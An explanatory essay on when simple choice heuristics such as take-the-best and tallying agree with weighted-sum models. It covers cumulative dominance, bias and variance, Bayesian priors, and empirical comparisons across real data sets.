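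Baucells Alibés and colleagues consider a committee filling a job. Its members may agree that experience matters more than languages but disagree about how much more. If one candidate cumulatively dominates the others, the committee can choose that candidate without resolving the disagreement.

### Three cues and 28 pairs

Hogarth and Karelaia worked through every possible comparison on three yes/no cues. The eight profiles, from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 0), form 28 pairs. In 19 of them, one option dominates the other. In the other nine, each option has at least one positive cue that the other lacks.

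| Pair | Running lead of the first option |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 1, 1, 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 1, 2, 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, −1 |

The lead falls below zero only in the last row. In the other eight rows, the first option cumulatively dominates, so the lexicographic rule is right whether the weights are compensatory or not. In the last row, the top cue favors the first option and the other two cues favor the second. If the weights are non-compensatory, the first option is better and the lexicographic rule gets all 28 pairs right. If they are compensatory, the second option is better and the rule gets 27 of the 28 pairs right (96%).

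The last number in each row is also the difference between the tallies. Tallying ties in six of the 28 pairs and has to guess, so with compensatory weights it gets 89% of the pairs right on average. In the last row it chooses (0, 1, 1), which is correct for those weights. Because of the ties, Hogarth and Karelaia also tested a hybrid that tallies first and breaks ties lexicographically. The hybrid gets every pair right with compensatory weights, and with non-compensatory weights its only mistake is on the last pair.

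More cues leave more room for conflict. The table below adds the cases of four and five yes/no cues. The last column gives Hogarth and Karelaia's figures for the most compensatory class of weights they considered. These figures count a pair as half right when the weights in that class do not determine which option is better.

| Cues | Pairs | Pairs that dominance settles | Pairs that the order of the weights settles | Lexicographic rule correct |
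|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 19 | 27 | 96% |
| 4 | 120 | 65 | 110 | 94% |
| 5 | 496 | 211 | 430 | 91% |

These scores assume the chooser has the cues in the right order. With three non-compensatory weights, swapping the second and third cues lowers the lexicographic rule's score from 100% to 93%. Starting with the wrong cue lowers it to 86% at best, and reversing the order lowers it to 71%. The naive rule, which picks a dominant option if there is one and otherwise guesses, would score 84%. Averaged over all six orders, the lexicographic rule scores 85%, compared with 86% for tallying, which needs no order.

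The scores also include every kind of pair once, whereas a real set of options may contain some pairs many times. Hogarth and Karelaia constructed a set of 16 options in which six had the profile (0, 1, 1) and two had (1, 0, 0), so 12 of the 120 pairs compared those two profiles. With compensatory weights, the lexicographic rule scored 80% and the hybrid 90%. Both had to guess between options with identical profiles. In a set that contained every profile except (0, 1, 1), the lexicographic rule made no mistakes.

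The rule scores at least 96% on the full set of eight profiles, where the cues are uncorrelated. Its success therefore doesn't require correlated cues, although a common explanation is that correlation lets the first cue carry most of what the others would add. The score depends on how often pairs turn up on which the rule and the weighted sum can disagree.

Hogarth and Karelaia studied 20 real data sets, using at most five cues and reducing each to yes or no. On average, one option dominated the other in 54% of pairs, and the two options had identical profiles in another 13%. All the simple rules they compared do equally well on these pairs, so any difference between the rules must come from the remaining third.

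### How likely and how costly is a mistake?

Listing every case becomes impractical with many attributes and several options, so Baucells Alibés and colleagues calculated how often one option would cumulatively dominate all its rivals. Their basic model assumes that each option has each yes/no attribute with the same probability p, independently of the others. Whenever one option dominates in this way, the lexicographic rule picks the best option, so the probability of dominance is a lower bound on the rule's chance of success, whatever the exact weights. For several options, they use the fixed-order form of elimination by aspects, which is the same as the lexicographic rule on yes/no attributes.

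Simple dominance would rarely guarantee that the two rules agree. With two options, ten attributes and p = ½, one option dominates or exactly matches the other about 11% of the time, compared with 67% for cumulative dominance. With five options, the chance that one option simply dominates or matches each of the others drops below 1%.

Baucells Alibés and colleagues computed the minimum for up to ten options and ten attributes. It falls slowly as the number of attributes grows, and it is very close to 1 when most options have most attributes (p = 0.8) or when the attributes are strongly correlated, so that an option with one attribute tends to have others.

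They also put a limit on how much a wrong choice can cost. Let the weights add up to 1, so that scores run from 0 to 1. Let r be the last of the k attributes up to which some option is ahead of or level with all its rivals on every running total. The lexicographic rule always picks such an option, so it can lose only on the k − r attributes that remain. At worst, the chosen option has none of these and a rival has all of them. Since these are the attributes with the smallest weights, their combined weight can't be more than their share of the number of attributes:

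loss ≤ (k − r)/k.

When (1, 0, 0) is compared with (0, 1, 1), r is 2 and the lexicographic rule loses at most one third, which happens when the weights are equal. The hybrid that tallies first chooses (0, 1, 1). Either rule can choose the lower-scoring option, depending on the weights, but the hybrid can lose far more. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it gives up a score of 0.98 for one of 0.02.

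The limit is weaker with more attributes. For yes/no attributes r is always at least 2, so with ten attributes the worst possible loss is 0.8. An average loss that large is very unlikely. When Baucells Alibés and colleagues averaged over how long the lead was likely to last, they found that the limit on the expected loss was moderate in every case they computed.

Their average still assumed the worst about every attribute after r. Carrasco and Baucells (2008), in *Tight Upper Bounds for the Expected Loss of Lexicographic Heuristics*, instead used what the probabilities imply about these attributes. When the attributes are independent, the option the lexicographic rule chooses is, on average, no worse on the remaining attributes than an option picked at random, so it will usually have some of them. The new limits on expected loss are substantially lower and guarantee good performance in many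 more cases.

Neither paper covers negatively correlated attributes, although hard choices usually involve them. Baucells Alibés and colleagues leave negative correlation to future work and say that it is not easy to model. Clean, central hotels tend to be expensive, for example, and once a traveller has crossed off the dominated hotels, each one left is worse than any other in some respect. With three yes/no attributes, the order of the weights fails to settle only one of the 28 possible pairs. But that is one in nine of the pairs where neither option dominates, and with five attributes the share is nearly one in four. So the lexicographic rule looks better on a raw list of options than on a shortlist with the dominated options removed.

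### Choosing among many options

Hogarth and Karelaia (2005), in *Simple Models for Multiattribute Choice with Many Alternatives*, tested simple rules in settings where a weighted sum over yes/no attributes gives the true preferences. Fixed-order elimination was highly effective over a range of conditions. When the preferences were quite compensatory, tallying with lexicographic tie-breaking did better. Both rules usually led to the same choices as the weighted sum, even though more options should make the choice harder by giving a lexicographic rule more chances to miss a better one.

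*Why Do Simple Heuristics Perform Well in Choices with Binary Attributes?* (Katsikopoulos, 2013) presents a theory of how well any such rule performs, for any number of yes/no attributes, any preferences and any number of options. As options are added, both rules first perform worse, then improve and approach perfection fairly quickly, even for the preferences that suit them least. In some conditions, whenever one rule is wrong or gives no answer, the other is right.

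The recovery occurs because, with enough options, one is likely to have every yes/no attribute, as Baucells Alibés and colleagues also found in their own calculations. If each of three attributes is a coin toss, an option has all three with probability 1/8, and the chance that at least one of 20 options has all three is 93%. That option dominates the others, so any sensible rule will choose it. With ten attributes, however, the chance for a single option is 1 in 1,024, and it would take about 3,000 options to have a 95% chance of a perfect one.

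This does not happen with graded marks. Suppose each hotel's marks for cleanliness, location and price are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. As the list grows, the cleanest hotel's mark for cleanliness gets close to 10, but its marks for location and price still average 5. With the traveller's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the lexicographic choice therefore has an average weighted total of about 7.5, while the highest total on the list gets close to 10. Hogarth and Karelaia stress that their conclusions depend on the attributes being binary.

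### How often the two rules agree on real data

Theory shows when agreement is certain, but not how often real data come close. Martignon and Hoffrage found non-compensatory weights in at least three of 20 data sets. Şimşek later used 51 data sets from fields including medicine, economics, ecology and sport, with 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 cues each. The task was to decide which of two objects had the higher criterion value.

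Şimşek estimated the weights with a form of regression that discourages large weights, always leaving out the pair being compared. Each data set had two versions, one with the cues as measured and one with every numeric cue split at its median into high and low. In the measured version, Şimşek rescaled every cue to run from 0 to 1, because cumulative dominance depends on units. Unlike coins, a house's age and floor area have no natural common unit, so switching from square metres to square feet could change which house leads on the running total.

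On average, 17% of the models fitted to the yes/no version of a data set had non-compensatory weights, and in 32 of the 51 sets the share was below 1%. Averaged over the 51 sets, the lexicographic rule still seldom gave a different answer from the weighted sum, so the agreement theorem explains only part of their agreement.

| Share of comparisons | Cues as measured | Cues split into high and low |
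|---|---|---|
| One option dominates, or the two are level | 25% | 51% |
| One option cumulatively dominates, or the two are level | 58% | 87% |
| The first differing cue agrees with the weighted sum | 83% | 93% |
| The weighted sum picks the right option | 79% | 74% |

Cumulative dominance accounts for most of this agreement, and a looser version accounts for more. If nine of ten cues favour one house, a weighted sum will almost certainly favour it too, though the tenth cue might outweigh the rest. Şimşek treated the sizes of the terms as random and counted an option as approximately dominant if it had at least a 99% chance of having the higher weighted sum. Applying this test to running totals raised the share of settled comparisons from 58% to 74% for measured cues, and from 87% to 92% for split cues.

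Part of the 93% agreement on split cues arises because splitting a cue discards information, which makes the weighted sum less accurate. The weighted sum picked the right option in 74% of comparisons on split cues and 79% on measured ones. The 83% agreement on measured cues is the better guide for anyone who has the full readings and could weigh them.

The lexicographic rule in these comparisons also took the order and direction of its cues from the regression. Anyone without a regression would have to get these elsewhere. Şimşek therefore concludes that simple rules can succeed on natural data by imitating a linear model, but not that any particular rule will. Some critics hold that such results apply only to fitting known cases. Şimşek replies that the theorems hold for a linear model however it was trained, so they also apply to its predictions about new cases.

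On average, the lexicographic rule was 93.5% as accurate as the weighted sum on measured cues and 97.6% as accurate on split cues. Its relative accuracy varied widely between data sets. On measured cues, it was 51% as accurate as the weighted sum in one data set and 111% as accurate in another.

If two rules agree on 83% of comparisons, their accuracies differ by at most 17 percentage points, but the agreement doesn't show which rule is more accurate. When the weights are exactly right, the weighted sum is by definition correct whenever the two rules disagree, so the lexicographic rule can at best match it. The weights in Şimşek's data were estimates, which is why the lexicographic rule could be more accurate in some of the data sets.

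## Why can ignoring later cues reduce mistakes?

Adding a cue to a weighted sum never reduces its accuracy if the weights are right, but it can if they are wrong, sometimes by a lot. If the cues are independent, one formula shows how strong a later cue must be, and how close its weight must be to the right one, to be worth adding.

### Signal and noise

In the earlier example of two houses, the task is to predict which will bring the higher return. We now assume that the cues are graded readings, such as floor area, instead of yes/no answers. On a useful cue, the better house is usually ahead, but its lead varies from pair to pair and is sometimes negative. The cue's signal, s, is the average lead, and its noise, n, is the standard deviation of the lead. We also assume that the leads are normally distributed and that the noise in one cue is unrelated to the noise in another.

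The weighted total of the leads then also follows a normal distribution, and the weighted sum picks the better house whenever that total is above zero. So

accuracy = Φ[(w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ) / √(w₁²n₁² + … + wₖ²nₖ²)],

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. The top of the fraction is the weighted signal and the bottom is the weighted noise. Noise grows more slowly than signal as cues of similar strength are added, because chance errors in different cues partly cancel.

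Now suppose there are five cues, each with a noise of 1. The first has a signal of 1 and the other four each have a signal of 0.1.

| Weights | Signal ÷ noise | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| First cue alone: 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 / 1 = 1.00 | 84.1% |
| Equal: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 / √5 = 0.63 | 73.4% |
| Correct: 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.04 / √1.04 = 1.02 | 84.6% |

The correct weight for each cue is proportional to its signal divided by the square of its noise, which here is just the signal. Strict tallying, which ignores the size of the leads, gets only 68.6% of pairs right.

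Readings this fine almost never tie, so take-the-best uses only the first cue here, which is the same as giving the other four cues a weight of zero. A weighted sum can also use those weights, so take-the-best can never beat the best weights. But it scores almost 11 points higher than equal weights and only half a point lower than the best weights.

### How strong must a second cue be?

Adding a second cue to the first at equal weight, with signal s and the same noise, raises accuracy only if (1 + s)/√2 is greater than 1, so s must exceed √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A cue with a signal of 0.3 points to the better house 62% of the time on its own, but adding it at equal weight lowers accuracy from 84.1% to 82.1%. Adding it at its correct weight of 0.3 raises accuracy to 85.2%.

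Similarly, when several equally weighted cues are already in the sum, another one helps only if its signal exceeds a threshold slightly below half their average. Adding weak cues one at a time can therefore lower accuracy before raising it. For example, if we add cues of signal 0.1 to one cue of signal 1, accuracy with equal weights falls to a low of 72.6% at eight weak cues and returns to that of the first cue alone only at 80. With correct weights, the same 80 weak cues would raise accuracy to 91%.

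Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, report a similar pattern for yes/no cues. They call information scarce when there are too few cues to give every option its own profile, as with two cues and eight options. By counting cases exhaustively, they found that take-the-best beats tallying in most small sets with scarce information. But tallying makes no mistakes when the cues include every possible one that is right more often than not.

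Stopping early is a bad idea when the cues are about equally strong. If all five had a signal of 0.5, the first cue alone would be right in 69.1% of pairs, while the equally weighted sum, which uses the correct weights in this case, would be right in 86.8%.

Overlap between cues shifts the balance back towards the first. Hogarth and Karelaia (2004), in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables*, worked out when a single graded cue predicts better than an equally weighted sum of k cues. Let c₁ to cₖ be the correlations of the cues with the criterion, and let r be the average correlation between the cues. The single cue wins if

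c₁ / (c₁ + … + cₖ) > 1 / √(k(1 + (k − 1)r)).

For two uncorrelated cues, this gives the same threshold of 0.41. If the cues correlate at 0.5, adding the second at equal weight helps only if it is at least 73% as strong as the first, because much of their noise is shared and does not cancel.

The weights don't have to be exact. In the five-cue example, the weighted sum beats the first cue alone as long as the weight on each weak cue is above zero and below about 0.21, roughly twice the correct value. But the sum gains at most half a point within that range, while a weight of 1 on each weak cue loses more than ten points.

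### How the weights go wrong

Suppose someone has n past pairs of houses and weights each cue by its average lead in those pairs. That average typically differs from the true signal by about 1/√n. With ten pairs, the typical error is 0.32, three times the signal of a weak cue, so a weak cue will get a weight with the wrong sign more than a third of the time.

In the five-cue example, correct weights on the weak cues would raise the signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 1.02. Errors in estimating the four weights from n past pairs lower it by about 2/n on average. The gain and the loss roughly cancel at 100 past pairs, so anyone with fewer would usually do better to leave the weak cues out.

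Stopping early requires starting with the strongest cue. Here, ten past pairs are enough to identify it more than nine times in ten. Identifying it would be much harder if the signals were, say, 0.5 and 0.4, but then picking the wrong cue would lower accuracy by less than four percentage points.

Statisticians describe this problem in terms of bias and variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use the standard breakdown of prediction error:

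total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Fitting the same method to many samples from the same source gives a range of results. Bias is the gap between the average of those results and the truth, and variance is how widely they scatter around that average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A flexible method can match many patterns, so it has little bias, but it also matches chance patterns in the sample, which raises its variance. A rigid method has less variance but more bias.

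Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 days. More complex curves fitted the sampled days better, but as complexity increased, the error on other days first fell and then rose, and a fairly simple curve predicted those days best. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve they knew. A curve too simple to match the true one predicted better than a much more complex one that could match it, because the complex curve changed so much from sample to sample.

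Setting the weak cues' weights to zero works the same way. It introduces a small bias of half a point in the example, but removes the variance that comes from estimating four weights.

Gigerenzer and Brighton apply the same reasoning to take-the-best. Almost any other method of learning from cases can reproduce any pattern of choices it produces, so if take-the-best is more accurate, it must be because it has less variance, not less bias. They compared it with a version that recalculates the validity of each remaining cue using only the pairs that earlier cues left tied. This version accounts for overlap between cues, which the ordinary validity order ignores.

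Take-the-best did worse than the more elaborate version when the cues were uncorrelated and had non-compensatory weights, even though it had no bias. It did better when every cue was as closely correlated with the criterion as possible and the cues differed only in how many pairs they separated. Variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in both cases. This is an important limit on the agreement theorem, because steep weights guarantee that take-the-best is right once its user knows the cue order, but not that the user will learn that order quickly.

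Searching too hard for a good order is another way to overfit. Gigerenzer, Martignon and their co-workers tried to predict which of two German cities has the larger population, using nine cues and 83 cities. They used half of the cities to find the best of the 362,880 possible cue orders. On the other half, that order predicted less well than ranking the cues by validity. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that the first few cues tend to be highly valid and remain so across samples, whereas regression has to estimate a weight for every cue.

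Regression loses accuracy on new cases when its weights are estimated from small samples. In their 2004 simulations, Hogarth and Karelaia generated sets of 20 options with graded cues, estimated the weights from ten options, and predicted which option in each pair of the other ten scored higher on the criterion. With five cues that were barely correlated, regression was right in 75% to 90% of the pairs it was fitted to and 62% to 84% of the new ones, depending on how predictable the criterion was. The equally weighted sum beat the best single cue in all five of these settings, by three to ten percentage points. With three cues that correlated at about 0.5, the best single cue beat both regression and equal weights in every setting, but it beat regression by only one or two points.

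People who weigh cues in their heads also apply the weights inconsistently. *On heuristic and linear models of judgment* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) rates a judge by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how closely her weights match the correct ones and one for how consistently she applies them. Her weighted judgment beats the best single cue only if the product is larger than that cue's correlation with the criterion divided by the highest correlation that any weighting could achieve. This threshold is 0.62 in one of the paper's settings, with three equally strong cues, and 0.80 in another, with unequal cues. In the five-cue example it would be 0.98.

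### When the outcome is noisy

The examples so far show what happens when some cues are much stronger than others. Hogarth and Karelaia (2003) instead compared rules when chance affects the outcome itself. They simulated options with four yes/no cues. Each option's true value was a weighted sum between 0 and 1, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0 (no noise), 0.4 (medium) or 1 (large). The cue readings were exact. They estimated the order of the cues from half of the options, then predicted which option had the higher value in each pair from the other half. They repeated this 10,000 times for each setting.

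The benchmark was the naive rule, which guesses unless one option dominates. It uses neither weights nor a cue order, so another rule's lead over it measures the benefit of knowing how important the cues are. The table shows the results for a set of 16 options, one for each possible profile, with weights of 0.52, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.10.

| Noise | Take-the-best | Tallying, with ties broken by take-the-best | Tallying | Dominance only | Top cue correctly identified |
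|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 83% | 73% | 70% | 100% |
| Medium | 62% | 62% | 60% | 57% | 54% |
| Large | 49% | 49% | 50% | 47% | 33% |

Without noise, take-the-best was 21 points ahead of the dominance rule. Take-the-best would have been right every time with the correct cue order, but a sample of eight options gave the full correct order in only 32% of trials.

Medium noise removed most of the lead. Hogarth and Karelaia ran eight combinations of options and weights, and in seven of them the best rule was at most five points ahead of the dominance rule. The gap was eight points in the other combination, where they had left out the profiles that lead take-the-best to choose wrongly. On average, the sample identified the top cue about half the time. With large noise, every rule scored between 45% and 51% in every combination, which is no better than guessing.

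Chance in the outcome accounts for only part of this. Someone who knew the true weights would be right in about 72% of the pairs in the table with medium noise and about 60% with large noise. Take-the-best with the true order would do equally well, because it agrees with weighted scoring for these weights. With the order it learned, take-the-best scored 62% and 49%, about ten percentage points lower in each case, because the learning sample was small and noisy.

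Noise also did not favour take-the-best over the other rules. Its lead over tallying shrank from 18 points to two as noise rose from none to medium, because noise makes both the weights and the cue order harder to learn. A non-compensatory rule has an advantage under noise only if its cue order is easier to learn than the weights, as it is when one cue is much stronger than the rest.

### Is less information ever better?

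Gigerenzer and Brighton argue from results like these that, beyond a certain point, extra information and computation make predictions worse, even if they take no effort. When this happens, they write, "minds would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies". The usual defence of simple rules is only that they save effort while losing some accuracy. The argument also contradicts an old principle, which Gigerenzer and Brighton trace to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the statistician I. J. Good, that a reasoner should use all the evidence available.

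Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), reply that it is never optimal to discard information. They argue that simple rules beat ordinary regression because regression sets its weights from the sample alone, even when the sample is small. A Bayesian method starts from a prior, which describes which weights are plausible before any data come in, and then adjusts it to the data. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to move the weights.

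Their first model, for tallying, assumes that the direction of each cue is known, so no weight can have the wrong sign, and that the weights are probably close to zero. A single number, η, sets how close. When η is large, the prior has almost no influence on the size of the weights, and the model becomes a regression with fixed signs. As η shrinks towards zero, each weight approaches about 0.8η, whatever the past cases look like. Only the ratios between the weights affect a choice between two options, and these all approach 1, so the model becomes tallying when the prior is infinitely strong.

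Their second model covers take-the-best. It makes a separate prediction for each cue, using that cue and all the others, and penalises the weights on the others. With no penalty, every prediction is the same as ordinary regression's. With an infinite penalty, each prediction uses its own cue alone, with a weight of 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity, so a validity of 0.7 gives a weight of 0.4. The model then chooses using the prediction furthest from zero, which comes from the most valid cue on which the options differ, just as take-the-best does.

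Parpart and colleagues tested priors of many strengths on 20 data sets that earlier researchers had used to compare simple rules with regression. They trained the models on 10, 20 or 115 pairs and repeated each test 1,000 times. For tallying, a prior of intermediate strength did best in all 20 sets at every sample size. They report the same for take-the-best, although they write only that the best prior was "usually" intermediate in their appendix.

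The tests also reproduced the findings that started the argument. With 10 or 20 training pairs, take-the-best beat ordinary regression in 18 of the 20 sets, and tallying beat it in 11. But when the researchers supplied the direction of each cue in advance, regression beat tallying at every sample size. Much of tallying's advantage came from regression giving some cues the wrong sign, as happens to the weak cues in the five-cue example.

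These works include no published answer from the heuristics researchers, whose main statements came earlier, but those statements outline one. Gigerenzer and Brighton hold that every learning method relies on assumptions about the patterns it will meet, and that no method can keep variance down without them. They do not claim that less information is always better. The useful question is then which assumptions suit which problem. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, add that it can be misleading to assume that optimising models are the way to understand how people and animals cope with uncertainty.

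The two sides largely agree on the mechanism. A prior is a bet in Gigerenzer and Brighton's sense, and both sides attribute the success of simple rules to the variance they avoid. They disagree about whether the best bet ever involves ignoring information. Parpart and colleagues are right in principle that it doesn't. Dropping a cue gives it a weight of zero, and if its correct weight isn't zero, some other weight does better. Gigerenzer and Brighton's examples show that simple rules can beat particular complex methods, but not that they can beat the best use of the same data.

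However, Parpart and colleagues' case is weaker for take-the-best than for tallying. Their penalty explains why take-the-best ignores the overlap between cues, but not why it relies on a single cue. That comes from the model's last step, which uses the most extreme prediction. If the last step is a majority vote instead, the same infinite penalty produces tallying. Parpart and colleagues also say that the second model is misspecified because it treats one outcome as several, so the general guarantee that a correct Bayesian model makes the best use of its data does not cover it.

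Choosing the strength of the prior is also difficult in practice. Parpart and colleagues compared about 20 strengths on the test pairs and found that performance peaked at an intermediate one. A person with ten past cases has to choose the strength before seeing any test pairs, and choosing it from those ten cases adds variance. The best strength stayed roughly the same as the training sample grew, so one that has worked on similar problems may serve as a default. But the best strength could differ between data sets, and the results do not show how well a strength chosen in advance would do.

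Anyone with past cases and a computer can handle unreliable weights better by shrinking them towards zero or towards each other than by dropping cues. Someone who has only a rough idea of which cue is strongest cannot do this. If that cue is much stronger than the rest, relying on it alone loses little accuracy, but if the cues are close in strength, counting them all is safer.

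## How have these rules scored against weighted models on real data?

Whether one good cue predicts better than a count of all the cues depends on how strong each cue is, which only real data can show. Since 1996, researchers have compared take-the-best and tallying with weighted models on data about cities, houses, schools, animals and many other subjects. The differences have mostly been small, and which method did best has often depended on how the researchers set up the comparison.

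### Scoring a rule on new cases

Suppose someone fits a regression to the returns on ten houses, using nine measured cues for each. The regression has ten adjustable numbers, nine weights and a constant, so it can match all ten returns exactly even if the cues are irrelevant. In that case it would correctly order all 45 pairs of these houses by return, but only about half the pairs of new ones.

Out-of-sample testing avoids this. The researcher randomly divides the objects into a training set and a test set. She sets the weights, cue order and cue directions from the training set alone, then counts how many pairs in the test set each rule gets right. She repeats this with many random divisions, because any single division may favor a rule by chance. She divides the objects rather than the pairs because otherwise a rule could be trained on Hamburg against Cologne and then tested on Hamburg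 against Bonn, which is not entirely new to it.

### Eighty-three German cities

The first comparison did not meet this standard. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested rules for judging which of two German cities is larger. They used nine yes/no cues and the 83 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which form 3,403 pairs. One cue was whether a city had a team in the top football league. When only one city in a pair had a team, that city was larger 87% of the time. Another was whether a city was the national capital, which was always the larger city but appeared in only 2% of pairs. Gigerenzer, Martignon and their co-workers later used the same cities and cues to search for the best cue order.

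Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who knew only some of the cities and some of the facts about them, with 500 people at each of 504 levels of knowledge. Simulated people using take-the-best who recognised only one of the two cities picked that one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein set this choice to be right about 80% of the time, the rate they had found among 26 Chicago undergraduates.

Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best and a tally weighted by validity each got 65.8% of pairs right, regression got 65.7%, and tallying got 65.6%. Take-the-best looked up about six of the 20 possible pieces of information per pair.

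Two other weighted models scored only about 62%. They subtracted points for every feature a city lacked, and most cities lack most of the features, so a city someone knew well could score lower than one they had never heard of. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made these models choose the recognised city too, the gap disappeared.

The order of the questions also affected the results. One of the rules, take-the-last, starts with whichever cue settled the previous pair. In the first run, the researchers paired the largest city with all the others, then the second largest, and so on. Take-the-last won by about ten points, because a cue that had just favoured a big city was likely to favour it again. When the researchers shuffled the pairs and repeated the test, take-the-last finished slightly behind take-the-best.

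All of these scores are for known cases, because the regression weights and the validities both came from the actual populations of all the cities in the quiz. The contest therefore showed that take-the-best can summarise these data about as well as a weighted sum, but not that it can predict new cities as well.

### Twenty data sets

In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the rules on 20 data sets from fields such as biology, economics and sociology. They trained each rule on half of the objects, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 1,000 times. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig report the average scores in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*. Among the methods, Minimalist is take-the-best with the cues in random order, and naive Bayes combines the validities of all the cues as if they were independent.

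| Method | Cues split into high and low | Cues as measured |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 73% | – |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | – |
| Regression | 68% | 76% |
| Minimalist | 65% | – |

Take-the-best beat regression by three percentage points when cues were split into two values, and it looked up an average of 2.4 cues per comparison, against 7.7 for regression and tallying. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences to predict how close take-the-best would come to regression, experienced decision theorists consistently guessed that it would be five to ten points behind, and nobody guessed that it would win.

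With the cues as measured, however, the two methods tied. Splitting the cues at the median lowered regression's score by eight points and take-the-best's by five. The tie is more relevant to anyone who has the full readings, since take-the-best's three-point win on the split cues mainly shows that regression loses more accuracy when information is coarse.

Because measured cues rarely tie, take-the-best decides nearly every pair on its first cue. Katsikopoulos and colleagues suspect that this makes the rule steadier, since three measured cues allow only three rankings of the objects, one for each possible first cue, while three cues split into two values allow six. They add that nobody has fully explained why the rule does so well.

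Ten of the 20 data sets came from a regression textbook. Textbook examples usually contain cues that someone has already judged relevant, which makes prediction easier for every method. Tallying probably benefits most, because it weights useless cues as heavily as good ones.

### Were the rivals strong enough?

*Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) pointed out that every rival in the 1996 contest was either regression or an approximation to it. Regression assumes that the effects of the cues add up, which is appropriate only for some problems. Matching regression therefore does not support Gigerenzer and Goldstein's conclusion that a rule can do without the norms of rational inference.

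They ran the city task again with four methods from psychology and machine learning. Two compared each new pair with stored examples, one was a small neural network, and one was a decision tree, which can use several cues in turn before choosing. Take-the-best beat all four when training data were scarce, and did almost as well as they did when most of the data were available. Katsikopoulos and colleagues put the turning point at about 40% of the data.

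The stronger rivals did not outscore take-the-best, but Chater and colleagues concluded that the city task hardly distinguishes between the methods. If stored examples, neural networks and regression all score about the same as take-the-best, its score is weak evidence that people use it.

Their own test was not fully out of sample either. They listed each pair of cities in both orders, which gave 6,806 comparisons. They trained the methods on a share of these and scored them on all 6,806. A 10% share would be about 680 comparisons, and each city would appear in about 16 of them. The test therefore measured how well a method fills gaps in its knowledge of cities it has already seen.

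Chater and colleagues also mention an earlier test on the same task, by Persson and Juslin in 1999, in which two methods beat take-the-best when data were scarce. One compared cities with remembered examples. The other was ridge regression, which shrinks its weights towards zero, much like the remedy Parpart and colleagues later proposed for unreliable weights.

### Sixty-three data sets

In *Learning From Small Samples* (2015), Şimşek and Buckmann ran a larger contest on 63 data sets of 13 to 601 objects each. Most of the sets came from the 1999 collection and from Şimşek's study of agreement between the rules, so the contest was not independent of the earlier work. They kept the cues as measured, trained each method on half of the objects and tested it on the other half.

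| Method | Pairs right, average over 63 data sets |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Decision tree | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Single cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

The single-cue rule uses the cue that was most accurate in training and guesses if the objects tie on it. It came within 1.3 points of logistic regression, which can weigh all the cues, so on average the other cues added very little. Take-the-best made about four more mistakes per 1,000 pairs than logistic regression. Tallying came last, as expected if the best cue is usually much more accurate than the others and there are enough cases to identify it.

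Şimşek and Buckmann then measured how quickly each method learns. They added one training pair at a time and never used an object twice, so each pair gave new information. Tallying, a compensatory rule, was generally the most accurate method when there were only a few training pairs.

This result differs from that of Katsikopoulos and colleagues because Şimşek and Buckmann let tallying compare the full readings and give one vote to whichever object was higher on each cue, which was enough to put it ahead. Katsikopoulos and colleagues had given tallying only split cues when they tested training sets of two to ten objects on 19 of the 20 older data sets. In those tests, tallying was slightly ahead with two objects, but take-the-best with measured cues led with three or more. With seven objects, take-the-best got 74% of pairs right, close to the 76% it reached with half the data.

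The later parts of the average learning curve are a less reliable guide to small problems, because only 34 of the 63 data sets were large enough to supply 20 separate training pairs, and only 11 could supply 100.

### Why counting leads at first

Tallying can start ahead and later fall behind, as in the following example. Suppose five measured cues make independent errors. The first is right in 90% of pairs and each of the others in 60%, but nobody yet knows these rates or which way each cue points.

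After one training pair, every cue fits the data perfectly, because the learner has set each cue's direction to match that pair. Take-the-best therefore picks a cue at random. A cue that is right 60% of the time has a 60% chance of being assigned the right direction, so its chance of being right on a new pair is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. For the strong cue, the chance is 82%. Take-the-best scores the average over the five cues, 58%. Tallying uses all five cues and scores 65%, because some of their errors cancel.

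Once the learner knows every cue's direction and which cue is best, take-the-best scores 90% and tallying 79%. Take-the-best overtakes tallying at some point before that, and sooner if the best cue stands out more.

A cue's direction can be learned from a few pairs. If a cue is right in 70% of pairs, the chance of learning its direction correctly is 70% after one pair, 78% after three and 84% after five. Şimşek and Buckmann calculated that after a single informative pair, any cue reaches at least 83% of the accuracy it would have if its direction were known. The directions of stronger cues take fewer pairs to learn, so mistakes are most likely for the cues that matter least.

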